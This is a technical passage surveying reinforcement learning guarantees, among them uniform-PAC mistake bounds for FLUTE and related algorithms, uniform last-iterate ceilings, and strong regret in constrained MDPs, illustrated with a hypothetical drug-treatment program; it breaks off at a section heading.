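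Lowering a threshold would catch more failures but also cause more false alarms. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a similar trade-off by changing a task at episode 20,000. Settings that detected the change sooner also produced many more alarms before it and more repeated alarms afterwards.

ORLC-SI's guarantee covers missed failures but does not directly limit the rate of false alarms. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) bounds both error rates for an alarm that responds only to changes that affect the robot's task. The method uses the costs the robot incurs in the new environment, so the robot has to act there before the alarm can sound.

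## FLUTE and problems too large for a table

ORLC-SI adapts its estimates to each patient, but it still keeps separate weights for every combination of state and action, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. If a state consists of ten measurements, each rounded to one of ten values, there are ten billion states, and the program may never see the same one twice. Visit counts are then useless, and UBEV's limit on mistakes, which grows at least in proportion to the number of states, is too large to be useful.

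The usual solution is to estimate values from a short list of numbers called features. The designer supplies a rule φ that turns any state and action into d features, and the learner works out how much weight each feature should have. In a linear decision process, the rewards and the transition probabilities are both weighted sums of the features:

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h and P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h(s′).

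The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The learner knows φ but not μ_h or θ_h.

Suppose φ describes how closely a patient on a given treatment resembles each of d typical cases. If a patient is 70% like case 1 and 30% like case 2, their chance of recovering by tomorrow is 0.7 times case 1's chance plus 0.3 times case 2's. Under this assumption, the value Q_h(s, a) of every policy is also a weighted sum of the same features, so the learner needs only d weights for each step, however many states there are. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA.

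### Why the usual intervals keep widening

The standard algorithm for these problems, LSVI-UCB, fits the weights to all past data by least squares and adds a bonus for unfamiliar cases. He and colleagues explain why such methods are not uniform-PAC, using OFUL, a similar algorithm for one decision per episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, OFUL's gap in episode k is at most of order

√(d ln(k/δ)) × (unfamiliarity of the chosen action),

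where unfamiliarity is the same factor as in ORLC-SI's intervals. The logarithm of k appears because all k past observations enter one regression. As in UCRL2 and UCBVI, it makes the learner retry bad actions forever.

UBEV avoided the problem by making each interval depend only on the visits to its own action. With shared weights, actions have no such separate counts, because every observation changes the estimates for all actions.

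### Sorting the data by unfamiliarity

He and colleagues instead divide the past data into tiers, which their paper calls levels. Each tier has its own regression, and tier l has a threshold of 2^−l. After each decision, the learner measures how unfamiliar the chosen action was compared with the data in tier 1. If the result is above 1/2, the learner adds the observation to tier 1. Otherwise it repeats the check with tier 2, where the threshold is 1/4, and so on.

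Every tier eventually fills up, because each observation that enters makes similar cases more familiar. If all patients are alike and get the same drug, tier 1 takes 3 patients, tier 2 takes 15, tier 3 takes 63, and the millionth patient falls in tier 10. Since a tier holds a limited amount of data, its bonus can use the multiplier

β_l = 6√(d·l·ln(dl/δ)),

which depends on the tier but not on the time.

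Each tier gives an optimistic estimate for every action, and in a successful run all of these estimates are valid. The learner therefore takes the lowest estimate for each action and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. Suppose two tiers give the new drug estimates of 0.90 and 0.75, and the old drug estimates of 0.80 and 0.78. The lowest estimate is 0.75 for the new drug and 0.78 for the old one, so the patient gets the old drug.

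The tiers also limit the number of mistakes. An observation reaches tier l only if the chosen action was already familiar from the observations in tier l − 1, which keeps its gap to at most a constant times β_l·2^−l. Gaps above ε can therefore occur only in tiers where 4^l is at most of order d/ε². Each tier holds of order d·4^l observations, so there are at most of order d²/ε² mistakes, up to logarithms, for all ε at once. This bound implies regret of order d√K, which is the best possible order.

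However, the intervals are wide. For a single drug and δ = 0.05, the published formula gives ±0.054 after a million patients, while UBEV's interval after a million visits was ±0.0042.

### FLUTE

FLUTE extends the method to episodes with several steps. Like UBEV, it works backwards from the last step. At each step and in each tier, it fits the weights to the observed reward plus the optimistic value of the next state. That value is estimated from the same data, so the interval must hold for every value function the fit could have produced. This raises the multiplier from order √d to order dH, ignoring the tier number and logarithms.

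If the next state's value combined all tiers, there would be more functions to allow for each time a new tier opened, and the intervals would again widen with time. FLUTE therefore keeps one value estimate for each tier:

V_h^l(s) = max over actions a of [ min over tiers i ≤ l of Q_h^i(s, a) ].

The estimate for tier 3 uses tiers 1 to 3 only, so opening tier 4 doesn't affect it.

Theorem 5.1 of the 2021 paper shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes at level ε is at most of order

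d³H⁵ ln⁴(dH/(δε)) / ε²

for all ε at once. The proof works like a budget. In an episode with a gap above ε, the bonuses at the H steps must add up to about ε, apart from chance fluctuations. Steps with a bonus below ε/(2H) can supply at most half of that. Larger bonuses occur only in tiers where 2^l is at most of order dH²/ε, and since those tiers have limited room, all the larger bonuses together come to at most order d³H⁵/ε. Each mistake uses up about ε/2 of this total, which leaves room for d³H⁵/ε² mistakes.

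For a ten-day treatment problem with 20 features and ε = 5, FLUTE's formula gives 32 million mistakes without the logarithms, which multiply this by about 2,000 when δ = 0.05. UBEV's formula gives about 10²³ for ten billion states and 4 treatments. But for the small problem with 20 states and 4 treatments, a linear description needs 80 features, and FLUTE's limit is 2 billion compared with UBEV's 640,000. FLUTE is useful only if a few features accurately describe a large problem.

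The bound can be improved. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*, criticise a rule in FLUTE that an observation can't go into a higher tier than the observation from the previous step. The rule makes estimates for later steps worse, which increases the number of episodes needed.

FLUTE is computationally efficient. LSVI-UCB takes on the order of d²AHK² operations for K episodes, and FLUTE takes that many times the number of tiers. The number of tiers is on the order of ln K if every feature list has length 1, and at most K otherwise.

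### Beyond weighted sums: the eluder dimension

*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) extended the tiers to problems that a weighted sum can't describe. The learner starts with a set of candidate functions, one of which is correct. Two numbers describe how hard the set is to learn. The first, d_K, measures the set's size, and (1/α)^d_K functions are enough to approximate every candidate to within α. The second, the eluder dimension d_E, measures how many new cases in a row the learner could fail to predict from the earlier ones.

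A case x is ε-dependent on earlier cases x₁, …, x_n if any two candidates whose squared differences on the earlier cases add up to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at x. Otherwise, x is ε-independent of them. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ > ε, every case is ε′-independent of those before it.

For weighted sums of d features, d_K and d_E are both of order d, but for other function classes they can be very different. Suppose a drug works in just one of a million patient types and nobody knows which. The set of candidates is small, with only a million functions. Yet each failure rules out only one type, so the eluder dimension is about a million.

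In this version, an observation's tier depends on its width, the difference between the highest and lowest predictions among the candidates that still fit the tier's data. With one decision per episode, the learner picks the action with the highest possible prediction, so that action's gap can't exceed its width. The number of mistakes at level ε is then at most of order d_K·d_E/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

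For longer episodes, Wu and colleagues propose an algorithm called F-UPAC-VTR. It assumes that the learner knows the rewards and a family of possible transition probabilities that includes the true ones, and that the true ones are the same at every step. Before each episode, the algorithm finds the members of the family that fit the data in every tier, picks the one whose best policy has the highest return, and plays that policy. The number of mistakes is at most of order H³·d_K·d_E/ε², up to logarithms, where d_E is the eluder dimension at scale ε/(8H).

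This bound covers episodes, not computing time. For linear functions, finding the most optimistic member of a set is easy. For general sets, Wu and colleagues say only that the difficulty depends on the set's structure and the optimisation method. They leave two broader classes of problem to future work. In many of those problems, the quantity that would sort observations into tiers is an average over states, which the learner would have to estimate from a single observation.

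### Frozen Policy Iteration

*Frozen Policy Iteration* makes a weaker linear assumption than FLUTE. For every policy, some weighted sum of the features must be within κ of the policy's Q-value at every state and action. The transition probabilities don't have to be linear, and adding features never breaks the assumption.

Earlier algorithms for this setting could learn from a reasonable number of episodes, but they had to either solve optimisation problems with no known efficient method or use a simulator that could return to any visited state. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) gives hardness results under a slightly weaker assumption, where values are linear for only some policies.

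Frozen Policy Iteration runs in polynomial time, but it requires deterministic dynamics: the same action in the same state must always lead to the same next state. Rewards may be noisy and episodes may start anywhere. Many simulated control tasks meet these conditions, such as moving a cart to keep a pole upright from a random starting position. The treatment program does not have deterministic dynamics, because two patients in the same state can respond differently to the same dose.

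The algorithm estimates a policy's value from the total reward that followed each action. Normally, these totals go out of date when the policy changes, and the learner can't go back to collect new ones because it may never see the same state again. The algorithm avoids this in three ways:

- It calls a state covered when every action there is familiar enough. In a covered state it takes the action with the best estimate, and in any other state it tries an unfamiliar action.
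- After an episode, it stores only the last step at which it tried an unfamiliar action, with the total reward from that step onwards.
- Once a state is covered, the algorithm fixes its action there permanently.

After the stored step, the episode passed only through covered states, where the actions never change again. With deterministic dynamics, every later policy would follow the same path from that step, so the stored total never goes out of date. If transitions were random, other paths from that step could leave the covered states even though the observed path did not. *Frozen Policy Iteration* leaves that case open.

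The uniform-PAC version runs this procedure at many accuracies at once. Each inaccurate episode adds one entry to a data set of limited size, so the number of inaccurate episodes is at most of order d²H⁶/ε². The bound for a single accuracy is only of order d²H⁴/ε². The two extra factors of H come from keeping the best action available at every accuracy. With 20 features, 10 steps and ε = 5, the uniform-PAC formula gives 16 million inaccurate episodes, half of FLUTE's figure.

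The experiments tested only the fixed-accuracy version, on the cart and a similar pendulum task with five random seeds each. The algorithm learned better with freezing than without it. To save memory, the program kept only the last 20 summaries of its data for each step, so it differed slightly from the algorithm in the theorem.

### The floor under ε

With a model error of κ, the floor that a gap must exceed by more than ε before it counts is

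C·√d·H²·κ·ln(H/κ),

where C is an unspecified constant. The table shows its size with C = 1, 20 features and 10 steps, where the largest possible return is 10.

| Largest error κ of the linear approximation | Floor under the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31 (more than any possible gap) |
| 0.001 | 4.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.51 |
| 0.00001 | 0.06 |

An error of 0.001 is one ten-thousandth of the largest return, yet it allows every patient to lose four of their ten symptom-free days, indefinitely, without any mistake being counted. The theorem gives no guarantee below the floor, so it no longer implies that the learner converges to the best policy. The designer also has to supply κ, which the algorithm uses to choose how many accuracies to run and which actions to rule out.

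FLUTE assumes that the linear description is exact. According to Zhang and colleagues, it can't handle model error because it always uses the lowest estimate from any tier, even if model error has made that estimate too low.

### Constant regret and the certified estimator

Zhang and colleagues asked when a learner's regret can stay below a fixed limit however long it runs. In the two-drug example, the regret of a uniform-PAC learner never passed 500. The argument for that limit relied on the smallest positive gap of any policy, which is tiny if a wrong action loses 0.5 in a state that only one patient in 10,000 reaches. Zhang and colleagues' bound depends instead on Δ_min, the smallest positive loss from a single wrong action in any state, which could still be 0.5 here.

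Cert-LSVI-UCB allows rewards and transition probabilities to differ from those of a linear decision process by up to ζ. If ζ is below order Δ_min/(√d·H²), then with probability at least 1 − 4δ the regret after any number K of episodes is at most of order d³H⁵·ln(1/δ)/Δ_min, up to logarithmic factors that don't depend on K. The algorithm doesn't need ζ or Δ_min as input.

The "certified estimator" in its name is an internal check. Each tier gives an interval for a state's value, and these intervals should overlap. If tier 3 puts the value between 6.0 and 6.75 but tier 4 puts it between 7.0 and 7.375, either the model is wrong or the data were unlucky. The algorithm then uses tier 3's choice and leaves that step out of its data. In a successful run without model error, this never happens. With a model error of ζ, it can happen only beyond a tier of order ln(1/ζ).

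Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of mistakes of order d³H⁴/ε² for all ε above a floor of order √d·H²·ζ, up to logarithmic factors. This limit is smaller than FLUTE's by a factor of H, and it covers the loss from every step onwards, not only from the start of the episode.

Some restriction on model error is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Du and others showing that when the error is large enough, finding a policy within 0.5 of the best can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. That result measures the error entry by entry, which is a weaker requirement.

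In practice, the constant regret bound may become useful only after a very large number of episodes. With 20 features, 10 steps and Δ_min = 0.5, the formula gives 1.6 billion lost symptom-free days, even without the factor ln(1/δ) and the other logarithms. That is the most that 160 million patients could lose in total. Like the uniform-PAC guarantee, the bound holds only in successful runs. Averaged over all runs, regret can still grow in proportion to K, but choosing δ = 1/K for a planned number of episodes K reduces that growth to order ln K.

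Δ_min can also be zero. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) defines it as the infimum of all positive losses, which is the largest number that no positive loss falls below. Suppose one drug is better for patients under 65 and another is better for patients over 65, with the difference shrinking to zero at 65. If age is continuous, patients can be arbitrarily close to 65, so the loss from choosing the wrong drug can be arbitrarily small. The infimum is then zero, and the bound is infinite.

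### No certificates, and no guarantee for neural networks

None of these algorithms outputs a certificate.

| Algorithm | What it assumes | Limit on mistakes at level ε, without logarithms | Efficient to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUTE | Exactly linear rewards and transitions | d³H⁵/ε² | Yes |
| F-UPAC-VTR | Known family with bounded eluder dimension | H³·d_K·d_E/ε² | Not in general |
| Frozen Policy Iteration | Every policy's values linear to within κ, deterministic dynamics | d²H⁶/ε², above a floor | Yes |
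| Cert-LSVI-UCB | Rewards and transitions linear to within ζ | d³H⁴/ε², above a floor | Yes |

FLUTE computes upper bounds on the best return but no lower bound on its own policy's return. Cert-LSVI-UCB computes a "pessimistic" value, but this is a lower bound on the algorithm's own optimistic estimate, not on the return of the policy it plays. Frozen Policy Iteration comes closest to providing a certificate. Its proof bounds each episode's gap in terms of the accuracies used at the H steps, so the algorithm could compute an upper bound on the gap after the episode, but not before it, because the states it will reach are not yet known.

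ORLC gets its certificate from a second backward pass that computes lower bounds. The same idea might work in a linear decision process, where every policy's value is a weighted sum of the features. Dann and colleagues say that certificates apply beyond the problems they studied, but they worked out the details only for finite tables of states.

Neural networks fall outside all four sets of assumptions. FLUTE, Frozen Policy Iteration and Cert-LSVI-UCB need features fixed in advance, while a network changes its features as it learns. Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can give misleading confidence. Bounds based on the eluder dimension don't require features, but they would be enormous for a large network because it can represent a narrow spike almost anywhere, like the drug that works for one type of patient in a million.

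Steier lists uniform-PAC guarantees for over-parameterised function classes, such as large neural networks, as an open problem. Such guarantees would have to rest on conditions that a designer could check from data. For the linear case, Steier suggests a test that fits value functions to data from a random policy and checks whether the prediction errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. If they do, the features are inadequate. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the features are adequate, because κ is the largest error at any state and a random policy may never reach the states where the error is largest.

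## The uniform last-iterate guarantee: a ceiling on the error of every episode

The bounds for FLUTE and its successors limit how many mistakes a learner makes, but not when it makes them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object that a uniform-PAC learner can therefore play a very bad policy in some late episode. Their motivating example is clinical trials, where patients should get better treatments as data accumulate. They propose a ceiling that applies to the gap of every episode and falls as the run continues.

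### From a count to a ceiling

A learner has a uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee for a failure probability δ if

P(Δ_t ≤ F(t) for every episode t) ≥ 1 − δ.

In optimisation, an "iterate" is the current version of a solution. Here it is the policy that the learner plays in episode t. The ceiling F is a product of powers of 1/t and log t, and it may grow only polynomially in log(1/δ). The definition literally allows a ceiling that never falls, such as F(t) = 1 in the treatment program, but the guarantee is useful only if the power of 1/t is positive. The proofs assume that it is.

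If the ceiling is 10/√t, the millionth patient's gap is at most 0.01. Under the uniform-PAC limit of 100/ε², up to 400 patients may have a gap above 0.5, and the millionth patient may be one of them. The ceiling also guarantees that the thousandth patient's gap is at most 0.32, while the uniform-PAC limit guarantees this only for the thousandth-largest gap.

A ULI guarantee implies a uniform-PAC bound. If the ceiling is 10/√t, patient t can have a gap above ε only if 10/√t is above ε, so t must be below 100/ε². There are therefore at most 100/ε² mistakes at level ε. In any run where the ceiling holds for every patient, this limit holds for every ε at once. More generally, a ceiling of order t^(−κ) limits the number of mistakes to order ε^(−1/κ), up to logarithms.

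The regret over the first K patients is at most the sum of their ceilings, 10/√t for patient t, and this sum is at most 20√K. For a million patients the bound is 20,000, close to the 19,900 from the mistake count.

The two guarantees differ in when mistakes can happen. If one drug is better than the other by 0.2, both guarantees allow at most 2,500 patients to get the worse drug. Under the ceiling, those patients must all be among the first 2,500, whereas under the mistake count they can come at any point in the program.

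Many papers use "last-iterate" for a weaker guarantee that covers only a final round T chosen in advance. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) points out that a learner can trivially achieve this by exploring for T − 1 rounds and then playing the average of its earlier strategies in round T. In a hospital, that would mean experimenting on every patient except the last. A ULI guarantee rules this out because it covers every round t.

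### How fast a ceiling can fall

No ceiling that works for all bandit problems can fall faster than 1/√t. If one fell as 1/t^0.6, summing it over K episodes would bound the regret by order K^0.4. But for any learner and any large K, there is a bandit problem on which the regret is at least of order √K, which is larger. This is because telling apart two drugs whose recovery rates differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² patients, so after t patients a learner cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than 1/√t.

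The gap can shrink faster on a particular problem. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (Zhan, Han and Zhang, 2025) proves that for a well-known randomised method, the expected gap of patient t falls as 1/t. However, the bound contains the smallest positive gap to the power −8. For two drugs that differ by 0.2, it is about 46 million divided by t, ignoring a constant. Since the gap can't exceed 0.2, the bound has no effect until about patient 230 million. But because it averages over all runs, it rules out a fixed fraction of runs keeping the wrong drug forever, which a ULI guarantee allows.

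### Why elimination works

Liu and colleagues show that several existing algorithms already have a ULI guarantee. The simplest is successive elimination. The learner gives each drug on its list in turn and keeps a time-uniform confidence interval for each recovery rate. When one drug's interval falls entirely below another's, the learner permanently drops the lower drug from the list.

If the old drug cures 70% of patients, the new one cures 50%, and the observed rates match these, the intervals separate when each has a half-width just under 0.1. With δ = 0.05, this takes about 940 patients on each drug, or 1,880 in all.

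The ceiling holds because the learner rotates through the remaining drugs. If K drugs remain after t patients, each has been given to about t/K of them, so its confidence interval has width of order √(K/t), up to logarithms. Every remaining drug's interval overlaps the best drug's, so its gap is at most of the same order. The learner can therefore give any remaining drug, even the worst, and stay below the ceiling.

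The published formula for the ceiling is √(14K·ln(4Kt²/δ)/t). For two drugs, it gives 0.03 at the millionth patient, three times the illustrative ceiling. It falls below 0.2 after about 17,200 patients, and every later patient in a successful run gets the better drug. A typical run starts giving every patient the better drug after about 1,880 patients, but the hospital can't count on this in advance.

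An unlucky start can also make the learner discard the better drug for good, but the probability of this is at most δ.

A learner can get a similar ceiling without discarding any drug. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a "soft" version that they trace to earlier work on contextual bandits. The learner picks each drug with probability roughly inversely proportional to its estimated gap. With a scale factor of 0.01, a drug worse by 0.2 goes to about 5% of patients and one worse by 0.5 goes to about 2%, so each adds about 0.01 to the policy's gap. The scale factor shrinks as 1/√t, and so does the ceiling. As with Thompson sampling, the guarantee concerns the policy's average, and a few patients continue to get a worse drug.

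### Why optimism fails

Hait and colleagues explain that low regret requires a good choice in most rounds, but a falling ceiling on the error requires one in every round. Optimistic learners whose bonus grows with the logarithm of the round number t, such as the standard bandit algorithm UCB, keep retrying bad actions forever. Each time they do, the error exceeds any ceiling that has fallen below that action's gap.

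The harder case is lil'UCB, a bandit algorithm whose bonus, like UBEV's, depends only on an action's own visits:

U(n) = √( [ln ln n + ln(6/δ)] / n ).

The algorithm tries a bad action only finitely often and meets the uniform-PAC criterion at a nearly optimal rate. But Liu and colleagues prove that it makes its last mistakes too late for a ceiling of order 1/√t to hold on the error of every episode.

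Their example has two actions and no randomness. Suppose every patient on the old drug scores exactly 0.7 on some measure of recovery and every patient on the new drug scores exactly 0.5. The learner gives the new drug whenever 0.5 plus its bonus exceeds 0.7 plus the old drug's bonus. With δ = 0.05, the new drug's bonus is 0.200185 after 160 patients have received it and 0.1996 after 161. After 161, the learner never gives the new drug again. After 160, it gives the new drug once more, when the old drug's bonus has shrunk below 0.000185, which takes about 226 million patients. The previous patient to receive the new drug is at about patient 12 million.

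The general argument follows the same steps. Let Δ be the gap between the two actions.

- At the last trial of the worse action, its bonus is only slightly above Δ, because one more trial will push it below. The proof bounds the excess by order Δ².
- The better action's bonus must be smaller than that excess, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√t.
- The last trial therefore comes no earlier than about 1/Δ⁴ episodes, so a mistake of size Δ occurs when Δ is at least of order t^(−1/4).

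For Δ = 0.2, the theorem's formula guarantees only that the last mistake comes after patient 8,400. It comes much later here partly because the bonus after 160 patients is so close to 0.2. The proof also overestimates how much one more trial lowers the bonus. The actual drop is only about order Δ³, which implies that the last mistake comes no earlier than order 1/Δ⁶.

This example shows that ULI is strictly stronger than uniform-PAC. The late mistakes do little harm, though, because the learner gives the new drug to 161 patients in all, and only one of them comes after about patient 12 million.

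### What the ceiling costs early on

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that optimistic algorithms usually have lower regret at first, but they expect algorithms with a ULI guarantee to overtake them eventually because elimination, unlike optimism, stops exploring. The table shows when this would happen in the two-drug example, with recovery scores of exactly 0.7 and 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The third column uses the bonus √(ln(2t²/δ)/n), which grows with t.

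| Patients treated so far | On the worse drug: successive elimination | On the worse drug: optimism with log t in the bonus | On the worse drug: lil'UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,880 | 940 | 200 | 90 |
| 1 million | 940 | 740 | 156 |
| 30 million | 940 | 940 | 160 |
| 1 billion | 940 | 1,130 | 161 |

Elimination takes about 30 million patients to catch up with the first optimistic learner, and it never catches up with lil'UCB. This is because elimination needs both drugs' intervals to have half-widths below 0.1, while an optimistic learner needs only the worse drug's half-width to fall below 0.2. With the same interval formulas, the optimistic learner's condition takes about a quarter as many patients on the worse drug.

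A hospital that wants to give the worse drug to as few patients as possible should therefore prefer lil'UCB in this example. The advantage of elimination is that a doctor can look at the list and see that the learner has dropped the drug for good.

An elimination algorithm can have lower regret than an optimistic one. *Optimal Arm Elimination Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (2025) constructs a problem in which the learner picks several actions per round and also sees the results of related actions. An optimistic learner keeps choosing within one group of related actions and learns little about the other groups. The elimination algorithm spreads its choices over the groups and has lower regret.

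### Longer episodes: a list of every policy

For problems with several steps, Liu and colleagues apply elimination to whole policies. Their algorithm starts with a list of all A^(SH) deterministic policies. It learns the transition probabilities, which are the same whichever policy the learner plays, and uses them to evaluate every policy on the list. Trying each policy in turn would make the ceiling grow with the square root of the number of policies.

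The algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it ignores the real rewards and uses an artificial reward that falls as 1/√n with the number of visits n to a state and action, so the least-visited pairs have the highest reward. Before each episode, it finds the remaining policy that would collect the most artificial reward and plays it. By the end of the phase, it has explored all the states and actions that the remaining policies can readily reach.

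The algorithm then switches back to the real rewards, which it knows in advance, and works backwards through the estimated transition probabilities to estimate the return of each remaining policy. The phase is long enough for every estimate to be within 2^(−m)/2 of the true return. The algorithm permanently removes any policy whose estimate is more than 2^(−m) below the highest one. Each phase is roughly four times as long as the previous one because halving the error takes roughly four times as many episodes.

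In a successful run, every policy still on the list in phase m has a gap of at most 4/2^m, which is 0.125 in phase 5. The learner could output this bound before each episode as an optimality certificate that, unlike ORLC's, never rises. This follows from Liu and colleagues' proof, though they do not propose it.

Theorem 5.1 gives the ceiling as a function of the episode number:

F(t) of order √(S³AH⁵/t) · ln(tSAH/δ).

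The dependence on t is the best possible, up to the logarithm, but the other factors are large. For the ten-day treatment problem with 20 states and 4 treatments, the ceiling is about 57,000/√t, ignoring constants and the logarithm. It falls below 10, the largest possible return, after 32 million patients, or 88 years at 1,000 a day. With the logarithm included and δ = 0.05, the number rises to 37 billion patients. One step near the end of the proof appears to drop a factor of H, and restoring it would make the ceiling ten times as high. For the same problem, the refined version of ORLC could issue a certificate of 5 after five or six weeks at the earliest.

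Adding up the ceilings gives a regret bound of order √(S³AH⁵K), ignoring logarithms. This is S × H times (here, 200 times) the √(H³SAK) bound that Zamir and colleagues proved for their variant of UCBVI.

The amount of computation is a more serious obstacle, because the algorithm evaluates every remaining policy before each episode. A problem with 3 states, 2 actions and 4 steps has 4,096 policies, which is easy to handle. One with 5 states, 2 actions and 6 steps has about a billion. The treatment problem has about 10¹²⁰, so nobody could run the algorithm on it. Liu and colleagues leave an efficient version to future work and suggest discarding individual actions rather than whole policies.

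They also leave open linear decision processes, where the number of states may be infinite and listing policies is impossible. But when each episode has only one decision, they handle infinitely many actions, such as drug doses on a continuous scale. If there are d features, the learner picks at most d actions in each phase to represent all the others, and tests only those. The ceiling is then of order √(d³/t), up to logarithms.

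### Work since 2024

*Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) discards actions state by state, as Liu and colleagues suggested, but in a harder problem where the learner sees only the total reward of each episode. After each phase, the loss of every policy built from the remaining actions is bounded. This property is required for a falling ceiling, although the paper states its result as a regret bound. The bound on the loss contains the product of the number of states per step and the number of actions, raised to the power H. For the treatment problem, that is 80¹⁰, or about 10¹⁹.

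*Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) gives an algorithm that eliminates policies from a structured family. A few policies generate enough data to evaluate all the others, so the learner doesn't have to try each one. This paper, too, bounds regret rather than the error of every episode.

*Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (Ju and Lan, 2025) comes closer to a practical algorithm. Its method improves one policy step by step, with a high-probability bound on the error of the latest policy. The number of samples needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε², which corresponds to an error of order 1/√t after t samples. The user doesn't have to set parameters that depend on unknown features of the problem. In the paper's experiments, the method needed 34 to 485 times fewer samples per policy evaluation than methods that estimate how quickly the process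 forgets its starting state. However, it works in one unbroken run with discounted costs, not in episodes, and it assumes that some optimal policy explores enough by itself. A good treatment policy may not meet that condition, since it should keep patients out of the worst states. Papers from 2026, such as *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* and *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, bound the latest policy's error when the learner must also respect constraints.

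Most recent work on last-iterate guarantees concerns games between two opponents, where the error measures how much either player could gain by switching strategy. Hait and colleagues explain that elimination fails in these games because judging a strategy requires data on how it fares against other strategies, some of which are bad choices for the opponent. *The Harder Path* (2025) proves that if each player sees only their own rewards, no high-probability ceiling on the error in the latest round can fall faster than t^(−1/4), although the average strategy can reach 1/√t. As one player nears the best strategy, the other player's actions become almost equally good, so the other player learns more slowly. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) reaches t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, in games with several states. Hait and colleagues show that if the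 players also see each other's actions, an efficient algorithm gives a ceiling of order 1/√t for all rounds at once.

None of these results gives an efficient algorithm with a 1/√t ceiling for ordinary episodic problems. A slower ceiling is easy to get with a randomized policy. Suppose the program randomly assigns a small share p of patients to an efficient method for finding a good policy, and gives everyone else the best policy found so far. The gap of this mixed policy is at most p·H plus the error of the best policy found. That error shrinks as 1/√(pt), so the best choice of p is of order t^(−1/3), and the ceiling falls at the same rate.

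For the treatment problem, the bound by Zhang, Chen and colleagues for finding one good policy gives a best share for the exploring method of about 6% at the millionth patient, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ceiling is then about 1.8 lost symptom-free days. The formula from Theorem 5.1 gives 57 days for the same patient, which is no restriction because a patient can lose at most ten, and it becomes the lower of the two only after about 10¹⁵ patients. But the 1.8 days is an average over the program's random choice, and the 6% of patients who draw the exploring method could lose all ten days.

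## Limits on harm that is counted apart from reward

A ceiling on the optimality gap limits how much reward a patient can lose, but not the harm that a rewarding treatment may do. A drug that clears symptoms quickly may also cause internal bleeding, and a learner rewarded only for symptom-free days is not penalized for prescribing it. The designer could subtract a fixed penalty for each day of bleeding, but sometimes no fixed penalty leads to the right policy.

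Suppose a ten-day program picks one of two drugs on the first day. On average, the strong drug gives 8 symptom-free days and 2 days of bleeding, and the mild drug gives 5 symptom-free days and no bleeding. The hospital accepts an average of at most 1 day of bleeding per patient. The best policy within that limit gives each drug with probability ½, for an average of 6.5 symptom-free days and 1 day of bleeding. If the program instead subtracts a penalty from the reward for each day of bleeding, the strong drug scores higher when the penalty is below 1.5, and the mild drug scores higher when it is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5 the drugs tie, so the program might give everyone the strong one.

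### A separate cost with its own limit

In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner receives a reward at each step and also incurs a separate cost between 0 and 1 that measures harm, such as 1 for each day of bleeding. Let C(π) be the expected total cost of policy π over an episode. The learner seeks the policy with the highest return among those whose C(π) is within a given limit. Some papers instead set a minimum for a second reward, which is equivalent.

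The optimality gap now compares each policy with the best one within the limit, so it can be negative. The strong drug has a gap of −1.5, because it earns more than any policy that respects the limit.

When gaps can be negative, a total can hide violations because negative gaps cancel positive ones. Suppose a learner gives ten patients the mild drug and ten the strong one. The expected cost is 0 with the mild drug and 2 with the strong one, so the average equals the limit of 1 although half of the episodes exceed it. The optimality gaps also cancel, since ten gaps of 1.5 and ten of −1.5 add up to zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a learner can therefore have zero regret while being unsafe in every second episode, and they note that driving too cautiously tomorrow does not make up for crashing the car today.

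They fix this by adding up only the positive parts, and they call the total strong regret. In the example, strong regret is 10 days of bleeding above the limit and 15 lost symptom-free days.

Strong regret, like the mistake counts for Thompson sampling, scores a randomised policy by its average. If the learner had tossed a coin for each of the twenty patients, about ten would still have received the strong drug, but no episode would have broken the limit.

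### Why the usual method swings between extremes

Primal-dual methods are popular in practice because they scale to large problems. They improve the policy for reward minus λ times cost, and they adjust the penalty weight λ as they learn, raising it when the policy's estimated cost is above the limit and lowering it when the estimate is below.

Suppose the price starts at 1.4, rises by 0.2 for each unit of cost above the limit, and falls by 0.2 for each unit below it. At 1.4 the strong drug scores higher. Its cost is 1 above the limit, so the price rises to 1.6. The mild drug now scores higher, and its cost is 1 below the limit, so the price falls back to 1.4. A learner that always plays the best policy for the current price alternates between the two drugs forever. Practical methods change the policy gradually, so each swing may last for many patients.

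The policies converge on average, so the usual regret bounds hold. Müller and colleagues attribute the cancellations to swings in the policies, not to a weakness in the proofs. They designed the first primal-dual algorithm whose strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K.

### Counting violations at every level

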